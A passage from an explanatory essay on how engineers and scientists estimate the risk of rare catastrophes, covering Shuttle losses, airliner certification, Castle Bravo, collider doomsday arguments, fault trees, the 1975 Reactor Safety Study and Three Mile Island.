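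Feynman made his own estimate for the engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each flight used an engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance was 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the problems that engineers already knew about.

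Feynman was harsher about the boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed their joints, and on several flights hot gas had eroded the rings. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort before the second. The rule of three, used alone, has the same weakness because it counts a flight with a damaged seal as one more success, even though seeing the seal would make an engineer more worried.

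NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, that chance would have been about 39%. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, since they are consistent with any average risk from roughly 1 in 20 to 1 in 500.

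The risk also changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which included lessons from 30 years of flights, to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Earlier analyses had produced figures from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. According to Hamlin, the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody was dealing with its main causes. The redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA had to stop using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more foam began to hit the spacecraft. A piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*.

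*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 flights before it, all without a loss, put the upper limit on the risk per flight at about 12%, which is consistent with a risk of 1 in 12. At that risk, NASA had about a one in eight chance of completing all 24 without a loss. Either NASA was rather lucky or the reconstruction is somewhat too high. A model built with hindsight could easily be off by a factor of two, but the managers' figure was off by a factor of thousands.

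### Why airliners are so reliable

Airliners look like a counterexample. Regulators approve a new model before it carries passengers, based on calculations that its critical systems will fail less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has done the 342,000 years of testing needed to confirm such a rate, but airlines then fly these aircraft for enough hours to check the calculations, which have nearly always been about right.

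The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and models can't establish such extreme reliability, and that the aviation industry achieves it by other means. He made the argument earlier in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

The official method is to test the parts and multiply their chances of failure. If an engine fails once in 100,000 hours, which a manufacturer can feasibly test, then two engines should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the engines fail independently, but one engine that explodes can damage the other. Testing also raises what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and no one has a complete list of those ways. To check that engines can survive hitting birds, testers fire freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, because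 thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed.

Small mismatches of this kind matter little for a machine that needs to run for 10,000 hours. But each tenfold increase in reliability means allowing for conditions ten times rarer, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Eventually, something nobody thought to test will matter. Downer calls the resulting failure a rational accident because the engineers had good reasons for their false belief.

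According to Downer, regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for about 70 years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades. Investigators may spend years finding out why an aircraft crashed, and what they learn still applies to the next model because it is so similar. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators traced the failures to stress at the window corners, which pressure tests had missed. Manufacturers have rounded the corners of airliner windows ever since.

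Concorde, the supersonic airliner, departed from this tradition. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for this, since it is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. But the evidence for Concorde's earlier reputation for safety was even weaker. Just before the crash, it had no fatal accidents on its record, but by the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a fatal crash every 17,000 flights or so.

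Resemblance to a proven design can also mislead. The Boeing 737 MAX belongs to one of the most heavily flown aircraft families in history, but two 737 MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 because of new flight-control software. Downer blames avoidable shortcomings in the design. The long record of the older 737s was good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but not about the new software.

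### What a new technology lacks, and the engineers' reply

A new technology has no long service record, and usually no similar technology has one either. Its developers may also keep changing it, in which case they may learn little about the next version from the hours they run the current one. Downer thinks nuclear power has remained in this position for decades. There were only about 400 working reactors in 2011, of many different designs, and after Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear experts argued that those accidents had little bearing on other plants. If so, the safe years at one plant have little bearing on the others either. Benjamin and colleagues count all the plants together and find three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the rate that the US reactor study of 1975 had predicted.

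Engineers have a reasonable reply to this. Downer cites the historian Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and Walter Vincenti, who argued that engineers want useful designs and seldom need philosophical certainty. Downer accepts this for ordinary machines but not for claims about reliability over a billion hours. That distinction seems right, because three thousand trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is low enough for many purposes.

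Engineers can also judge a machine by how it was designed and tested, not only by how often it has failed. They can build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, or keep a design simple and change a little at a time. They can test the materials first, then each part, then the whole, which Feynman said is the usual way to develop aircraft engines. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so it found the faults late and at great expense. Careful design and testing can justify a strong prior belief that a machine is safe before its first full trial. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this evidence is less help with software. A beam that holds three tons will also hold two, but a program that copes with a heavy load may still fail on one odd combination of ordinary inputs.

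Benjamin and colleagues suggest a more practical method of checking how wrong first estimates have been and adding a margin. Just before *Challenger*, the Shuttle's actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. They put the same ratio at about three for the early Atlas rockets and ten for the Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz. For Delta it was close to one, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing. An engineer with a truly new design might therefore multiply the calculated risk by three to ten.

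This is another reference class, and again the new technology may not belong in it, but using it is still much better than treating the first calculation as complete. The margin shrinks as engineers gain experience. In these rocket programmes, the chance of losing a flight roughly halved over the first 40 launches because rockets failed and engineers fixed the cause each time. Thor failed in five of its first ten launches, a record that a fertility clinic could not accept for its first ten gene-edited children.

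## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Benjamin and colleagues advise multiplying a new rocket's calculated risk by three to ten, which makes sense when that risk is about 1 in 100. Some safety reports give a risk of 1 in a billion, often for disasters that would kill everyone. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of such disasters, so most of the evidence is the analyst's reasoning, which may contain a mistake.

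### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this possibility matters. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the safety argument is sound. A report can only give $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs $P(X)$, which also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound, written $\neg A$:

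$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if the report is flawed, and gives that another 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = (0.999 \times 10^{-9}) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-6}$$

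The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. The same correction would barely change a reported risk of 10%.

To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair allowance for error, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Here too, the fit of the reference class is uncertain, since physicists may make fewer serious errors than medical researchers. On the other hand, retraction rates leave out errors that nobody noticed or that weren't bad enough for a journal to retract the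 paper.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in several places, and Ord and colleagues separate three of them. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the asteroid's measured position and speed and a decision about which other planets to include. Finally someone has to do the calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory ($T$) and the model ($M$) are adequate and the calculation ($C$) is correct:

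$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

A safety argument depends on an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. A theory can be adequate without being exactly true, as Newton's theory of gravity is for predicting the paths of most asteroids. If the theory, model and calculation each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the whole argument has a nearly 3% chance of failing.

Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts make fewer mistakes, perhaps one per 1,000 simple calculations.

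Theory failures are rarer and harder to guard against. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the ground that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. His calculation left out radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, because nobody had discovered it yet. A physicist who left it out today would make a modelling mistake. The ozone forecasts of the early 1980s are closer to a model failure, since they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

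### The bomb that was twice as powerful as expected

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a model failure, one made by expert physicists who knew the stakes were high. In their account, the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

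The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form, which a bomb can make for itself when neutrons hit the lithium. Both of the natural kinds of lithium can supply it:

$$\mathrm{n + {}^{6}Li \rightarrow {}^{4}He + {}^{3}H}$$

$$\mathrm{n + {}^{7}Li \rightarrow {}^{4}He + {}^{3}H + n}$$

Slow neutrons can split lithium-6, but only fast neutrons can split lithium-7, which makes up more than 92% of natural lithium. Splitting lithium-7 also releases a slower neutron, which can then split lithium-6. Ord and colleagues describe lithium-7 as "decaying", but it is stable until a neutron hits it.

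The designers had some warning that lithium-7 was not inert, though the usual story is that they treated it as if it were. In March 1953 the chemist Willard Libby told the US Atomic Energy Commission's advisers that lithium-7 also yields tritium, and said that someone should measure the reactions before the government built a $150 million plant for lithium-6. The measurements were still poor a year later. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one branch of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's.

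The story is plausible but apparently false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos calculations show lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. They asked the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore to check with its own computer codes, and it got similar results. They suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. Few records survive of how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and Bates and Chadwick think its cause may never be fully understood.

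Bravo is still a good example of experts getting an important number badly wrong, but seventy years later nobody can say for certain whether the fault was in the model, the data or the arithmetic. An analyst estimating $P(M \mid T)$ and $P(C)$ from past failures therefore has to rely on histories that may be wrong, and the history of Bravo misled Ord and colleagues.

The people running the test relied only partly on the best estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo* that the task force had asked the designers for a maximum yield as well as a likely one, and that the maximum was high enough to cover 15 megatons. The task force used the maximum to protect people and the likely yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on a limit he personally set above 15 megatons, which may have saved the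 crews.

Ogle's margin allowed for an error in the yield, but it did not protect people downwind. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton bomb tested later in the series produced a cloud almost as large. The fallout forecast was a separate argument, and it failed independently of the error in the yield.

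### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some of the same physicists had faced a question with far higher stakes twelve years earlier, when Edward Teller suggested at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Robert Oppenheimer took a train that summer to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and how the two concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought the chance very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

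The best-known written analysis is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, from 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which energy is gained when pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse with the rate at which it is lost when hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They assumed that each fusion reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely version of it could give. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and a value above 1 means that the reaction dies out.

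They lacked measurements, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, for example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched, even at energies where electrical repulsion would usually keep them apart. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

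A margin of 1.6 is smaller than the error in Bravo's yield, which would be alarming if a bomb could heat air to such temperatures. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also supported their conclusion with an extra energy loss in a large volume of hot air, where X-rays would collide with electrons and carry away more of the electrons' energy. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. They also couldn't rule out some less simple way for the air to burn.

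Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the missing measurements, without telling the experimenters the purpose. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans.

Choosing pessimistic numbers thus protected against not knowing the fusion rate, but it can't protect against a process that the analysts have left out. Wiescher and Langanke point to one missing from the 1946 report, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled its share in the atmosphere. This reaction had no bearing on whether the air would ignite, but the analysts had missed it even though it involved the nucleus they were studying. Teller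 told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### Two in a billion

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened, some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued from theory that strangelets small enough to be made in a collider would probably not be stable enough to be dangerous, and that a collider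 like RHIC was unlikely to make them.

Physicists also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years with at least as much energy as RHIC's beams, without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this reasoning. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it produces flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up on its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

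Dar and colleagues looked for head-on collisions in nature, which occasionally happen when two cosmic rays meet in open space. Any slow strangelets made in these collisions would drift in the galaxy's gas until a new star formed from it, and would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, which limits how many strangelets there can be.

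Let $p$ be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The calculation gave an average of about $10^{16}p$ strangelets per star. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and the strangelets had about 10 billion years to accumulate, so strangelets would destroy $2.5 \times 10^{16}p$ stars a year. Observed supernovae number fewer than five per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Allowing strangelets to add at most half as many again gives

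$$2.5 \times 10^{16}\,p < 2.5 \times 10^{-3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 10^{-19}$$

RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Dar and colleagues concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years.

Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish. An error wouldn't necessarily mean that RHIC would destroy the Earth, but the chance of disaster given an error would have to be less than about 1 in 1.5 million for the second term of the formula to stay below 2 in a billion.

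In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent identified possible flaws in the limits drawn from cosmic rays. He accepted that these flaws did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. That case is a reason to think the chance of disaster was tiny even if the supernova argument failed.

### Why survival is weak evidence

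*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different flaw in many safety arguments after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival for more than four billion years, which those arguments cited as reassurance, does not by itself show that such catastrophes are rare.

If 999 out of a thousand Earth-like planets were destroyed before anyone evolved to study them, the inhabitants of the last one would still look back on billions of quiet years, just as they would if planets were almost never destroyed. Anyone who uses those years as evidence of safety is assuming that someone would have been there to record a failure. Philosophers call this problem an observer-selection effect.

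The chance that the safety argument is wrong matters more for some dangers than for others. If strangelets blew up a distant star, astronomers on Earth would live to see it, so the supernova count is fairly good evidence about strangelets. The count is poor evidence about vacuum decay, another feared result of collider experiments, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state. A bubble of the new state would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could watch this happen elsewhere and report it.

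Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around the problem by using the Earth's age relative to other planets. If cosmic catastrophes were common, they reasoned, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. From this they derived an upper limit on the risk from accelerators, which Ord and colleagues give as one in a trillion per year, far lower than the earlier figure of 2 in a billion.

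*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* later corrected this correction. It points out that if catastrophes arise at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first four billion years is the same whenever it formed. A late formation date is therefore evidence about the risk only if the catastrophe would also have prevented planets from forming. Vacuum decay might do that, but hostile robots spreading through space, another danger Tegmark and Bostrom considered, probably would not.

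### Three arguments about black holes

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no one has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

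The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano with three layers of argument, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

- Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't, cosmic rays would have been making stable ones for billions of years. Electric charge would have stopped those inside the Earth, which is still here. A black hole from the LHC could be a new danger only if it shed its charge quickly but did not evaporate, and known physics makes that combination unlikely.
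- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers can see that these dense stars live much longer than that.

Ord and colleagues thought this much better than a single chain of reasoning, but still not enough. They set an arbitrary limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, this meant the product $P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ could be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for such a low figure and wanted further analysis before the LHC started.

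The figure seems easier to defend than they acknowledged. An error in the white dwarf calculations would not affect the theories of evaporation, so most errors in the paper would not put the Earth in danger. A stricter limit, such as one that counted future generations, would be harder to meet.

Johnson raises a more practical worry about who checks the safety argument. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, came from its theory division, and Giddings was about to take up a visiting post there. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". This doesn't make the physics wrong, but people who expect a particular answer are less likely to find a mistake in it.

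### How far to trust the correction

The weakest part of the formula is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, because it asks how likely a disaster is when the best argument about it has failed. Going back to the report that gives a risk of one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the answer depends almost entirely on this number:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
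| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use. The formula therefore can't replace a report's number with a better one, but it can show what someone has to believe to accept that number, which is often a surprisingly strong claim.

A sensible way to choose the value is to estimate the risk from the remaining evidence. For strangelets, that evidence includes the theoretical reasons to think they are unstable or positively charged. The history of collider safety suggests that the first factor, $P(\neg A)$, is much higher than 1 in 1,000 for a new argument. Within ten years, physicists found a gap in the Moon argument, overturned the 1999 assurance about black holes, and noticed the observer-selection problem. The same history suggests that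 most flaws are harmless, since physicists repaired or replaced each argument and still found no serious danger.

Doubt about a safety argument should raise a very low estimate of risk, because almost any other value is higher than, say, one in a billion. Doubt should lower a very high estimate for the same reason, and it could move a middling one either way.

Another objection is that the method seems to forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and even a minute chance of billions of deaths looks unacceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible. The strangelet risk counts as plausible because physicists had worked out in some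 detail how strangelets might grow. A determined critic could invent a mechanism for many harmless experiments, and the formula alone gives no way to dismiss it.

The method also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example then becomes

$$(0.9 \times 10^{-9}) + (0.1 \times 10^{-6}) \approx 10^{-7}$$

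This is still a hundred times the reported risk. The method still allows confidence in some small probabilities. Lottery operators, for example, can rely on odds smaller than one in a million because they can check the draw and count the winners.

When nobody can test a danger in this way, the remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the second term in the original example falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend having outsiders repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

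The gain depends on the arguments being independent. If a flaw in the first meant a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw in the second, perhaps because both used the same data or came from the same group of colleagues, both would fail once in 10,000 cases. The second argument would then cut the unknown part of the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Johnson recounts an example from the LHC's construction. In 2007 one of its magnet units burst during a test because the designers had overlooked what the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed it too. If each review had had an independent 1 in 10 chance of missing the fault, the chance of all four missing it would have been 1 in 10,000. It is much more likely that the reviewers all made the same assumption.

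## Why a system's risks cannot be added up from its parts

A second safety argument helps much less if it shares the first one's flaws. The same is true of backups in machines, such as a reactor's spare pumps.

### How a fault tree combines failures

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. The analyst writes the failure at the top, for example a reactor losing its cooling, and lists its direct causes below. The analyst connects these causes to the failure with an "and" gate if all of them must occur, or an "or" gate if any one is enough, then repeats the process for each cause until the tree reaches parts with known failure rates. To estimate the probability of the system failure, the analyst works up the tree, multiplying the probabilities at each "and" gate if the causes are independent and adding them at each "or" gate, which is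 nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if a valve sticks, or if two pumps both fail, either of which could do the job alone. The valve sticks once in 100,000 demands and each pump fails once in 1,000. Then

$$P = 10^{-5} + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Real trees are far larger, so analysts use software that takes shortcuts with the arithmetic. *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment) reports that the standard shortcut gives wrong results in a significant share of cases.

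A bigger problem is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. They may share a power supply, a room that can flood, or a mechanic who fits the same wrong part to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both. If $p$ is the chance that one pump fails and $\beta$ is 5%, the chance of losing both is

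$$\beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2 = 5 \times 10^{-5} + 9 \times 10^{-7} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

If two pumps each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If 5% of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause that stops both, that chance rises to about one in 20,000, or roughly 50 times as high. If the shared cause would also stop a third pump, adding one would cut the risk of losing every pump by only about 2%.

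In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around electrical cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators kept the core covered with water by using pumps meant for other jobs. A fault tree that treated the cooling systems as independent would have put the probability of this accident near zero.

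The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples, so 100 parts have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An engineer who checked one combination an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about two and a half years for the pairs and another 81 for the triples. Most combinations are harmless because the parts never affect each other. But analysts have to decide which ones to ignore before checking them, and dividing the work among specialists makes the dangerous ones harder to notice.

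### The 1975 reactor study

The US reactor study whose critics worried about missing scenarios was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The commission licenses American reactors. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people on the study for three years, at a cost of around $4 million. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails.

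Rasmussen's team wrote in the summary that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because the roughly 50 plants then running had never had a meltdown. Such reactors had operated for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could only rule out a meltdown rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The team estimated 1 in 20,000. They also estimated that a person's yearly chance of dying from an accident at any of 100 plants was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. They thought their probabilities for fatal reactor accidents were accurate to within a factor of five.

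The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. For example, Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but had given operators no credit for improvising as they did at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were sure that the stated uncertainty was "greatly understated", because the team had too little data, had used some questionable statistics, and could not quantify common-cause failures. They added that nobody can draw a complete fault tree, so any result is open to revision.

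In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Defenders of the study disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. It argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that Rasmussen's team had been too sure of their numbers.

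### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The mathematician John Kemeny chaired the presidential commission that investigated. His *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979) traces the accident to a fault that was "extremely small and unimportant".

In the accident at Three Mile Island, the flow of water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as it should have, but it stuck open when the pressure dropped, and cooling water escaped. According to the President's Commission on the accident, a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency cooling came on automatically. A gauge seemed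 to show that the system had too much water, which the operators had been trained to avoid, so they cut the flow. About half the core melted, though the containment building held in most of the radioactivity.

Other investigators blamed the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think this explained the fundamental causes. Physics Today quotes its conclusion that, given the faults in training, control-room design and regulation, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, notes in *Supplemental View* that the equipment performed better than expected, since the Reactor Safety Study had implied that such poor cooling would cause much more damage and a larger release of radioactivity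 inside the plant.

Fault trees had helped to find the right kind of accident, although the accident is often described as a defeat for them. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, even though nobody could rely on the final number. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match these findings.

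The number has also proved more accurate than its critics might have expected. Benjamin and colleagues counted three meltdowns, four times as many as the study predicted, and at the predicted rate the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately raises the total to five, or one in 3,000 reactor-years, but those three were hardly independent, since one tsunami knocked out the backup power for all of them. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Still, an estimate that was off by a factor of about four is fairly good for an event that nobody had yet observed in such a plant.

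### What people miss in an incomplete tree

To account for missing scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick added a row labelled "other". To fill it in, an analyst has to judge how much is missing. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people can do this, using a tree of reasons why a car might not start.

The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. A second group saw a tree with three branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems". They counted only about half as many there as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

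*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not fully correct for the gap. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other" covers, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. All three seem likely to affect readers of a long official risk study. The bias is also harder to detect with an unbuilt technology, because nobody has a full tree to compare with the incomplete one.

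### Whether some systems are bound to fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from Three Mile Island that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely affects the others much. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

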